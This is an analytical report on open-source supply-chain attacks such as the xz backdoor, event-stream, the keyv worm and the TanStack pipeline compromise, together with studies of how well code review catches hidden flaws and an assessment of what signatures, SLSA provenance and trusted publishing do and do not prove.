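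| Fraction found (*d*) | Unknown attacks if one is known | Unknown attacks if two are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 198 |

The number of known attacks like xz depends on what counts as similar. Xz may be the only known attempt to reach most of the world's Linux servers, but at least one other attacker earned a maintainer's position and then misused it, in the 2018 attack on event-stream, a JavaScript library.

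Even with *d* fixed, one discovered attack is very little evidence of how many were missed. If each attack has an independent one in ten chance of discovery, an average of nine are missed before the first is discovered, but there is a 10% chance that none are missed and a 12% chance that 20 or more are. The estimate also depends on prior beliefs. Someone who initially considered every possible total equally likely would expect 18 unknown attacks after learning of one, instead of nine.

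These problems matter less than the fact that nobody knows *d*. Freund gave some reasons for thinking it is not tiny, at least for the most valuable targets. He said developers had caught a few other attempted backdoors over the years, at earlier stages. He also thought only about ten projects offered the kind of access to SSH servers that xz did, and expected people to watch them more closely from now on. If he is right, there are unlikely to be dozens of hidden attacks of exactly this type, although an attacker could choose a different kind of target.

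However, people found the xz backdoor because its code was slow and caused memory errors, and a more careful attacker could have avoided both. In practice *d* varies between attacks, since clumsy ones are easier to find. Known attacks are therefore likely to be clumsier than unknown ones, and studying them may make the defences look better than they are.

An attack's chance of discovery also changes over time. In 2023 Jia Tan was already well established in the project, but even a perfect audit of that year's releases would have found no backdoor because none had been added yet. An attacker at the same stage today would be just as hard to identify. LWN thought it likely that the people behind xz had other operations under way, with different identities and methods. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one about a well-resourced group.

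### Earned trust: event-stream and the OpenJS emails

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a widely used npm package for handling streams of data. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, a contributor called right9ctrl won Tarr's trust by making a series of useful changes. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event stream* says right9ctrl offered to help maintain the library and Tarr agreed. Snyk notes that such handovers are common because they keep a project going when its author no longer has the time or interest.

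On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which carried the attack. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains how it worked. The attacker had encrypted the harmful code and disguised it as test data, much as Jia Tan did later. The decryption key was the description of Copay, an app for storing Bitcoin, so the code could be decrypted only inside that app. There it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their private keys. Snyk counted nearly 8 million downloads of the malicious package, but it did nothing to almost all of the people who downloaded it.

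The discovery of the event-stream attack also resembles Freund's. A programming tool that relied on event-stream began to print a warning about an outdated encryption function. One developer looked into it in late October but could not explain it, and another traced it to the attack about three weeks later. npm says it was notified on 26 November, 78 days after the new maintainer added the dependency, though developers had raised the alarm publicly some days before.

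In both cases, a developer with no connection to the project investigated a side effect unrelated to the intended harm. That this happened twice suggests the open-source community is quite good at following up such side effects. But an attack with no visible side effects would not have been found this way, and would still be missing from the record.

In April 2024, about two weeks after Freund's disclosure, two foundations that support open-source work reported something similar. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam described a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts popular JavaScript projects. The emails resembled one another but came under different names. They urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in one project without saying what these were, and asked it to make the sender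 a maintainer. The foundation gave nobody access. Its staff recognised a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects hosted elsewhere and alerted the projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam compare this with Jia Tan's approach, and both did involve pressure from several unfamiliar names. But these senders had contributed very little, while Jia Tan had been sending good patches for months before Kumar and Ens began to complain. It is much easier to refuse control to a stranger than to a colleague who already does much of the work. None of the senders got far enough to show what they wanted the access for, either. The alert is therefore good evidence that maintainers had learned to recognise the crude version of the approach, but little evidence of whether they would recognise a patient one. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also concede that the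 good security practices they list would not stop a persistent attempt.

### Stolen accounts: keyv and bee-js

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can skip all this. On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. The library had about 127 million downloads a week, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). The attacker added malicious files directly to the main copy of the code and immediately published a new version. That version carried valid provenance because the project's own pipeline built it.

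The attacker had included a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole passwords and access tokens from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to infect the packages those developers maintained. By the next day it had reached more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installs a month. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports 1,381 infected versions of 868 packages, so the 1,300 in its headline seems to refer to versions.

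The attackers did not need to prepare for long inside keyv or write much new software. TechRadar reports that in May 2026 people claiming links to a criminal group had published the source code of an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, and invited others to adapt it. The keyv worm was one of several that followed.

Three months later, on 9 November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) reported that attackers had used compromised maintainer accounts to publish malicious versions of bee-js, a JavaScript library, and Swarm Desktop, a related application. Here too the attackers saved themselves work, because the malware received its commands through infrastructure that an earlier piece of malware, SleepyDuck, had already used.

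Abusing the build pipeline can be just as quick. In May 2026 an attacker hijacked the pipeline of TanStack, a collection of web development tools, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* (GDS K S, 2026).

### Is patience rare because it is hard?

The xz operation took 28 months from the first patch to the first backdoored release. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, count more than 500 patches under Jia Tan's name across several GitHub projects. They also looked for signs that more than one person used the account. A program grouped the account's GitHub discussions by features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, and the clearest split was into two groups. One style was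 common in early 2023, the other dominated from the middle of that year, and the first returned when the backdoor was added.

This fits Freund's impression of a team with mixed experience, but it is weak evidence because the method divides any collection of writing into groups, even the work of a single author, whose style may change with subject or mood. Even if Jia Tan was one person, the attack took more than two years of skilled work and, as far as anyone knows, gained the attacker nothing.

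Other parts of the attack may have been harder than gaining trust. The event-stream attacker seems to have gained it with a modest number of contributions and an offer of help, and LWN judged that a patient attacker has a good chance of reaching a trusted position in many important projects. Freund thought that a skilled person could get a backdoor into some open-source project, but that most projects would not provide access to so many machines. The xz attacker had to find one that did, then build a route from a compression library into the SSH server. Keeping that route hidden was harder still, and the attacker failed to do it.

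For ordinary criminals, the better explanation is probably that quicker methods exist. A thief can use stolen passwords or cryptocurrency within hours, so it matters little if security companies spot the theft the next day. Such a thief has no reason to spend two years becoming a maintainer when a stolen account gives access to a library with 127 million weekly downloads.

Someone who wants to read a government's files for years would have no use for a worm that causes an international alarm within a day, but a hidden backdoor that only one key can open would be ideal. LWN suggests that such attackers have seldom needed to plant one because software already contains so many accidental flaws they could exploit. It also raises the possibility, which it admits may be wishful thinking, that better security has made those flaws harder to find and pushed some attackers towards riskier, multi-year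 operations. If so, further improvements in defences against quick attacks would make long operations more attractive to anyone with the money and a strong enough reason.

Patient attacks may also be less rare than they look. The keyv worm sent stolen credentials to a public GitHub repository labelled "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again", so it was never going to stay hidden for long. Suppose investigators found all of 100 quick attacks but only a tenth of 20 patient ones. They would know of 100 quick attacks and two patient ones, so patient attacks would look ten times rarer than they were.

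## How often do human reviewers catch deliberately hidden flaws?

Several research groups have planted security flaws in code and asked developers to review it, to test whether they notice the flaws. The results vary widely with the kind of flaw and with what the reviewers think they are looking for.

### Flaws planted for an experiment

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security problems. It had seven known flaws, and nobody found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily better at it. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites this experiment for the view that finding one flaw can take several reviewers, which makes manual review expensive.

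Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws, but reviewers often aren't told to look for them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, therefore asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change without telling them that the study was about security. The change was about 140 lines of code in a program for managing employees' holidays. Every reviewer's copy contained one security flaw, caused by using what a user types without checking it first.

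For 80 of the reviewers, the flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command where the program expects ordinary text. Programmers learn about this from textbooks, and 52 of the 80 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewers had a version that accepted negative numbers, which a user could exploit to gain something undeserved. Only 14 of them (21%) found that. (The paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

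The researchers then revealed that the code contained a security flaw and invited people who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven found the negative-number flaw, but 60 people never found the flaw in their copy. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that people were paying attention. Eight of those who missed the negative-number flaw said they mistook this bug for the security flaw. An ordinary bug can apparently distract reviewers from a security flaw in the same patch.

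A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether asking for a security review at the start helps. All 150 participants reviewed the same 160 lines of a website's user-registration code, which contained two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords unencrypted into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two professional security engineers who tried the task beforehand had found both flaws.

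| Instructions to reviewers | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the flaws. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was the short one that covered both flaws. Reviewers with no security instructions made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%), while the other three groups made 127 of 234 (54%), about four and a half times the rate. The paper's figure of eight times is the ratio of the odds of finding a flaw.

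The participants' explanations fit these results. One who missed the logged passwords had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", and another assumed that someone else would assess security. The only person to find the logged passwords without being asked worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake. Prompting reviewers less directly seems to do little. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment that primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before reviewing code. The priming did not significantly change their reviews, and they paid attention to security only intermittently.

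These flaws looked like honest mistakes, as a careful saboteur would want. But the researchers chose well-known types of flaw and made sure that everything a reviewer needed was in the change itself, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. Real maintainers might also do better than the participants, who had never seen the code before and whose only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. On the other hand, 357 of the 522 people who opened the second experiment didn't finish it, so those who did were probably more diligent than average.

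### Which flaws get past real reviewers

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied reviews that people had done as part of their normal work on Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system that requires review of every change. From 404,878 reviews, they picked out 516 in which a reviewer caught a security flaw and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that later turned out to contain one.

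The researchers found the flaws that reviewers caught by searching review comments, and those they missed by working back from bug reports, so the size of each group reflects how they searched. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has ever noticed. The 58% figure therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch flaws. The comparison between different kinds of flaw is more useful.

Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a person can recognise from a single line. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 8 of 66 faults in access control, the code that decides who may do what. They missed all 13 failures to verify that data was authentic. In general, reviewers did well when a few lines revealed the problem, but badly when finding it required running the code or understanding more of the program. Reviewers are therefore likely to miss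 backdoors, which often work by weakening access control or authentication. The xz backdoor, for instance, interfered with the checking of login keys.

In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw when the review was longer, and less likely when the change was spread over many directories. They also did better with authors whose work they had reviewed before. Many maintainers say that they read a familiar colleague's patches less carefully, but they also know what that person's code normally looks like, and in Chromium OS this knowledge seems to have more than made up for any loss of care. However, the code authors were presumably honest, so the data can't show what happens when a familiar colleague is hiding something.

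Neither the author's experience nor the number of reviewers significantly affected whether a flaw was caught, and people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss one. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites several studies that linked more reviewers to better security, and one, on the related Chromium project, that contradicts them. It also cites a count that found only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

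Later researchers have studied what reviewers notice in other projects, but have not repeated the comparison with what they miss. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) analysed 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, an encryption library, and PHP, a programming language, and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a study of ten popular JavaScript projects in which security problems came up in few pull requests, but developers resolved most of them during the review.

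### The hypocrite commits

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran the best-known test on maintainers who didn't know about it. They wanted to know whether a stranger could get a flaw into the Linux kernel by hiding it in a useful patch. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls such patches "hypocrite commits".

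The University of Minnesota researchers first used a program to find three "immature vulnerabilities", places where kernel code already had some of the ingredients of a security flaw. They then found three minor bugs whose fixes could add the missing ingredients. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) quotes a timeline showing that they sent five patches under false identities between 4 and 21 August. Three of the five contained real bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes LWN. Maintainers accepted none of the three, although the bug was not always the reason. The researchers say in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that the harmful patches never got further than email.

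The maintainers refused all three patches, but three is too few to measure how good their defences are. If they normally accepted half of all such patches, they would still refuse three in a row one time in eight. Refusing a patch for a reason other than its hidden flaw protects users only until the author fixes whatever the maintainer objected to.

A group of security professionals and academics sent a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, to the organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper, objecting that the researchers had experimented on open-source developers. The dispute became widely known in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, received more faulty patches from the university, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. On 22 April the technical advisory board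 of the Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Four days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper, writing that they had studied the kernel community without its consent.

The maintainers had treated deliberately flawed patches as routine in 2020, then mistook honest but poor patches for sabotage in 2021. Machek pointed out that Kroah-Hartman, in a message on 29 April, still described commits from university addresses as submitted in bad faith. He asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too.

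The developers also re-read 435 commits connected with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and someone had already fixed another 25. About 15% of the commits had therefore contained mistakes when maintainers accepted them, although nobody seems to have intended any deception. These results are better evidence about ordinary review than the three planted bugs are, but they don't give a detection rate because there is no matching count of the bad patches that maintainers rejected.

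Even with many developers searching, it was hard to find everything that one group of contributors had written. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for their help. The university apologised again on 9 May, and its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added that the board's list had missed a visiting student, who had sent four patches from a private email address. The board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, and planned a guide for researchers who work with kernel developers.

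### What a 30% chance adds up to

These studies don't give a single figure for the chance of catching a deliberately hidden flaw. For illustration, we can assume a 30% chance each time someone reads the change, which is between the 2022 experiment's results of 12% for reviewers with no security instructions and 54% for reviewers who had them.

If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, two reviewers who work independently both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so there is a 51% chance that at least one catches it. In general, if each reading has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent readings succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an attack needs eight malicious commits, as many as Jia Tan made in the xz repository, and each is read once, the chance of catching at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

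On these assumptions, even mediocre review is a serious obstacle to a long attack, because each additional commit gives reviewers another chance to catch the attacker. But the result depends heavily on how carefully each reviewer reads. Suppose reviewers who trust the author skim the code and catch a hidden flaw only 5% of the time.

| Who reads each commit | Chance of catching a single commit | Chance of catching at least one of eight |
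|---|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers | 51% | 99.7% |
| One independent reviewer | 30% | 94% |
| Two reviewers who trust the author | 10% | 56% |
| One reviewer who trusts the author | 5% | 34% |
| Only the author | 0% | 0% |

With one trusting reviewer, the attacker has about a one in three chance of being caught over eight commits, and a 10% chance if the work fits into two. Review poses no risk to an author who can approve their own work, as Jia Tan could by 2024.

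Many projects also accept some changes without review. If reviewers read a random half of the commits and catch 30% of the flaws in those, their chance of catching at least one of eight flaws falls from 94% to 73%. An attacker who can choose which changes skip review would be much less likely to be caught. Imtiaz and Williams found that few popular packages had every recent update fully reviewed, which suggests that opportunities to avoid review are common.

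Reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy, with a 55% chance of being caught on each reading, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but a second reviewer raises it only to 45%, because both reviewers usually miss the hard flaws. If every flaw had a 30% chance, the second reviewer would raise it to 51%. If an attack uses eight flaws that are equally likely to be all easy or all hard, one reviewer has a 67% chance of catching at least one, compared with 94% if every flaw had a 30% chance. An attacker who can tell the two kinds apart will choose hard flaws, which lowers the reviewer's chance to 34%. The Chromium OS results suggest that real flaws differ at least this much.

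The calculation also treats a catch as the end of the attack. A maintainer who finds a hidden flaw may well take it for an honest mistake, explain the problem and ask for a better version. An attacker whose flaws get through 70% of the time has a 91% chance of success within two attempts. Review protects a project much better when a suspicious flaw leads someone to re-read the author's other work, but the Minnesota affair showed that this takes a lot of labour and can be unfair to honest contributors.

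The easiest improvement is probably to ask reviewers to look for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, only 3% of reviewers with no security instructions found the logged passwords, compared with 46% of those who were asked to look for security problems. At those rates, the chance that eight readings would catch at least one such flaw rises from 22% to 99%. The gain in practice would be smaller, because people in an experiment see the request once and follow it, while a maintainer who sees the same reminder on every patch will probably stop noticing it.

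### The two-person rule

Requiring a second person to approve every change removes the bottom row of the table. A patient attacker whose colleague trusts them would then have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being caught over eight commits, up from zero, if the 5% assumption is about right. That is a substantial obstacle, but the rule doesn't make anyone read more carefully.

The rule also depends on the two accounts belonging to two people. *Attributing open source contributions is critical but difficult* describes ways to make a GitHub profile look more trustworthy than it is. It reports 573,043 email addresses that somebody else could claim in the histories of important projects, along with the credit for old contributions made under them. A reviewer who looks up a newcomer's record may therefore be judging the newcomer by another person's work.

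Users of a package have had little way of knowing whether a project follows a two-person rule. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification includes a Source Track, a set of requirements for recording how each change entered a project. The records show the accounts involved, whether the change met the project's review requirements, and whether the repository had branch protection, a setting that stops people from changing the main copy of the code without following the rules. A company can then refuse any package whose records don't show a second approval.

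Without such a policy, the records have no effect, according to SLSA. SLSA also presents the Source Track as a response to convincing-looking malicious pull requests, which seems optimistic because a reviewer who studies a patch for an hour can leave the same record as one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds. The main benefit is that a maintainer can no longer skip the second approval without leaving evidence that users can check automatically.

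Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) said that human review was the usual way to look for malicious commits because no reliable automatic method existed, but that it was prone to error. One compared finding such commits to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

### When there is only one maintainer

A two-person rule is impossible in a project with one maintainer. XZ Utils had only one for most of its history, and the documentation section of the Linux kernel has only one now. If large companies refused every package that lacked a second approval, they would have to drop many libraries they can't easily replace, or pressure the maintainers to find a second reviewer.

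A rule that requires maintainers to recruit a colleague could make it easier for attackers to gain positions of trust in small projects, even as it makes those positions harder to misuse. A tired maintainer who must satisfy the rule has a strong reason to accept whoever offers, and a patient attacker will be among the most willing candidates. The second person Lasse Collin found for XZ was the attacker, Jia Tan.

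Paying the existing maintainer avoids this problem. It gives the maintainer more time for review, though it doesn't add a second reviewer, and longer reviews in Chromium OS were more likely to catch flaws. A paid maintainer would also need less help from strangers. If he had been paid, Collin might have shared the work more slowly or rebuilt every release that Jia Tan made, though he would still have had little reason to be suspicious.

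Through shared maintenance, a foundation or a group of companies could employ reviewers for small projects that lack them, with each reviewer covering several projects. If a library receives 20 changes a month and each takes half an hour to read properly, reviewing them takes ten hours, so one person working 150 hours a month could cover 15 such libraries. For widely used software, this is cheap compared with the damage an attack could do.

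A reviewer who divides their time among 15 libraries won't know any of them as well as its maintainer does, and many of the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers missed required a wide understanding of the program to spot. Keeping each reviewer on the same projects for years would help, since reviewers did better with authors whose work they already knew. The reviewers would also become attractive targets, because an attacker who joined the group or bribed a member could get changes approved in 15 libraries. Withholding commit rights from reviewers would be safer, since they could then block a change but not add one.

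Companies could also start with their own dependencies. Participants in the meeting described by Hamer and colleagues wanted more support for small projects that may not want to adopt security practices themselves. They mentioned that Alpha-Omega, an initiative that funds open-source security work, had succeeded with Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing. That work involved auditing Airflow's dependencies and finding or creating alternatives to some of them. Dropping a library that nobody has time to review is sometimes easier than finding a reviewer, and it avoids imposing rules on a volunteer.

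Automatic tests can help when nobody else reviews the code. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that only luck and manual review have stopped known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. They built Lily, a tool that looks for signs of a backdoor in new commits and releases by feeding programs unusual inputs, as OSS-Fuzz does. They tried it on 63 real and invented backdoors in 13 programs, running each test 20 times for ten minutes. Lily found the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases, and it found every backdoor at least once.

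Lily did much better than the human reviewers in the experiments, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. It also isn't influenced by a contributor's two years of good patches. But its results depend on the small programs that feed inputs to the software under test, and in one case where these were old and basic, it succeeded in only 39% of runs. Somebody has to write and maintain these programs for each project, and in a project with one maintainer, that person also decides what gets tested.

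## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Signatures and provenance records help users check where a file came from, while code review examines what a change does. Users need this check because a release can pass through several servers and accounts on its way to them, and someone could replace the file at any of these points.

### What a signature binds together

To sign a release, the maintainer's software runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The software then combines the fingerprint with the maintainer's private key, a long secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can calculate the fingerprint of their own copy and check it against the signature.

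SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible fingerprints. An attacker who wanted to substitute a different file with the same fingerprint would need about that many attempts, which would take more than 10⁵⁷ years at a trillion attempts a second. Attackers therefore try to steal a signing key or to become a maintainer who holds one.

A valid signature ties the exact contents of a file to a key. The user still has to find out who controls that key and decide whether to trust them. The signatures on the backdoored xz tarballs correctly showed that the files had come unchanged from Jia Tan, which didn't protect users because Jia Tan was the attacker. An identity check like Debian's might have deterred the attacker, though an intelligence agency could presumably supply someone with convincing documents.

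Maintainers often keep the same signing key for years, which causes two problems. New users have to find the right public key and avoid a false one. Anyone who copies the private key can sign files on their own computer, and the owner may not find out until a malicious release appears.

### Signing with an account instead of a key

Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need to store a signing key. The signer logs in through an existing account, and the account provider confirms the signer's identity to Sigstore. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The signer's software signs the file and deletes the key. A public log records the signature and when it was made, and nobody can edit the log without detection. Users can then confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

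With Sigstore, maintainers no longer keep a signing key that a thief could copy, and users can look for a familiar account instead of a string of digits. But anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner. Under the older system, someone who stole a maintainer's GitHub password still lacked the signing key on the maintainer's computer. Sigstore's log partly makes up for this, because owners can search it for signatures they did not make. In the xz attack, Sigstore would have tied the tarballs to an account that the attacker had created and controlled.

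A build pipeline can also have an identity of this kind. The company that runs the pipeline can confirm which build instructions are running and which repository they come from. Provenance records and trusted publishing both depend on this confirmation.

### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record lists the package's fingerprint, the repository and exact commit it was built from, the build instructions, and the system that ran them. In most cases the build system makes and signs the record, so the maintainer cannot simply fill in different details.

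A provenance record would have been more useful than a signature against the xz attack. If distributions had accepted only tarballs that a pipeline had built directly from the public repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered build script in the repository, where anyone could read it. This would have made the attack harder but not prevented it, since Jia Tan could commit code there without approval.

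How far users can rely on a provenance record depends on the build system. The SLSA specification defines three Build Levels:

| Build Level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has a provenance record | Someone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform produces the record and signs it | Code in one build may interfere with another build or get at its credentials |
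| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The source code or the build instructions may be malicious |

According to SLSA, users at Level 2 trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while users at Level 3 trust the platform. However, projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by using shared build instructions written by others, and they then also have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

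### Trusted publishing

A package registry has to decide whether to accept each upload. For years most projects stored a publishing token in their pipeline, and anyone who had the token could upload a new version from anywhere. GitHub says that in recent attacks, thieves usually take stored secrets and publish malicious packages from their own machines.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with the pipeline's identity. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, says it is meant to reduce the need to share long-lived credentials with outside systems. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how it works on npm. A maintainer first tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow (a file of instructions for the pipeline) may publish the package. Whenever the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. npm checks the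 token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes. Optimism's developer guide, *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, adds that this credential works for only one package.

npm introduced the feature in July 2025, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that every package published this way gets a provenance record automatically. PyPI, RubyGems and other registries also support trusted publishing. npm has made the alternative less convenient too. According to the OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*, npm planned to revoke its oldest type of token from December 2025 and limit new publishing tokens to 90 days. Some projects kept a long-lived token anyway, because npm accepted only one trusted workflow per package and they needed several. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations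 for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit in September 2026.

### How an attacker published as TanStack

TanStack, which publishes its web development tools as 295 npm packages, used trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of these packages in about six minutes, all with valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which the project began publishing the same day, explains how the attack happened.

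On 10 May the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories and renamed the copy to make it less noticeable in lists of copies. That night the attacker added a file of about 30,000 lines to it, using a false identity named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. At about 10:49 UTC the next morning, the attacker opened a pull request, presenting it in the title as unfinished work to simplify part of the build.

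GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before the pipeline runs a newcomer's code. TanStack's main tests required that approval and never ran. But another automated job, which measured how a proposed change would affect the size of the finished software, was set to start without approval, and it ran the attacker's code at 11:11.

The developer who wrote this job had seen the danger and given the job read-only access to the repository. That restriction did not apply to a shared store of downloaded files, which the pipeline kept to save time. By 11:29 the attacker's code had put altered files in the store. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch (the separate line of development that held the changes), so anyone who looked at the pull request afterwards would have seen no changes in it.

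Nothing more happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged another contributor's legitimate bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow fetched the altered files from the store and ran them. They broke the project's tests, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step, but by then the attacker's code was running on the same machine. That code took the pipeline's identity token from the machine's memory and uploaded the packages itself. npm received the first batch at 19:20:39. A second merge had meanwhile started another run, and the second batch arrived at 19:26:14.

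The attacker never had a maintainer's password or a stored npm token. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory for the attack, notes that the attacker did not need permission to change TanStack's repository either. Code review could not have caught the attack, because the changes the maintainers merged were harmless. A trusted-publishing credential is never stored, as Optimism's guide says, but it must exist while the pipeline is using it, and the attacker needed only a few minutes to exploit it.

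Installing an infected package ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program also found and infected other packages the victim maintained. SLSA reports that the worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, reports that OpenAI found that two employee devices were affected and a limited set of credentials was stolen, but found no evidence of harm to customer data. *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached its publisher, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code the company delivered to users.

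An outside researcher published a detailed analysis at about 19:50, listing 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack says this took 20 minutes, but in its own timeline the analysis comes nearly half an hour after the first upload. Its postmortem also credits two different people with the discovery. By about 21:00 the maintainers had checked all 295 packages and started marking the malicious versions as unsafe. The maintainers could not remove most of these versions themselves, because npm does not let them remove a package that other packages depend on. They had to wait for npm's staff, and TanStack says this left the malware available to install for hours longer.

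As with xz, the attacker's mistakes helped expose the attack. The attacker broke the tests, and TanStack says the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The attacker had also copied code from an earlier attack without removing the credit to its author, so researchers recognised it quickly.

### Did Build Level 3 fail?

SLSA said that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, after several reports described the malicious packages as having valid provenance at Level 3. Those reports implied that SLSA's highest Build Level had failed. The mistake was easy to make because the malicious packages' records looked exactly like those on TanStack's legitimate releases. A signature can be genuine at either level, so a user has to know how the build platform works to tell which level applies.

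A SLSA Level 3 build platform must prevent a build from planting files in a store that another build uses, accessing the platform's secrets, or influencing later builds. The TanStack attacker did all three, so SLSA argues that a platform meeting these requirements would have blocked this route.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but TanStack's postmortem supports its claim here. TanStack found that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the job that ran a stranger's code, the shared store, and the token that other code on the machine could read. Isolating the store would therefore have stopped it. SLSA does not claim that Level 3 would stop every attack on a pipeline, and nobody has shown that it would.

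By SLSA's own account, no Build Level shows that the source code or build instructions were written with good intentions. The specification also does not cover the setting that let a stranger's code run without approval. Requiring the expected repository, workflow and build system would not have helped users either, because TanStack's records named the right ones.

One sign of trouble was available outside the records. Both release runs had ended in failure, yet packages had appeared on npm while they were running. SLSA suggests an automatic alert for this and thinks that it could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic for TanStack, where outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour and much of the later delay came from npm's rule on removing packages. The alert would also have depended on the attacker breaking the tests. (Independent rebuilding is another possible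 check, because someone else's machines would not share the altered store.)

GitHub has since changed its platform. In a July 2026 summary of its defences, it reports that in June it stopped less trusted jobs from changing the shared store, though they can still read it. A standard component for fetching code now also refuses a stranger's code by default in the situations attackers most often exploited. These changes are probably more useful than advice to maintainers, because they also protect projects whose maintainers have never heard of the problem. GitHub still says that no single security feature can stop supply-chain attacks.

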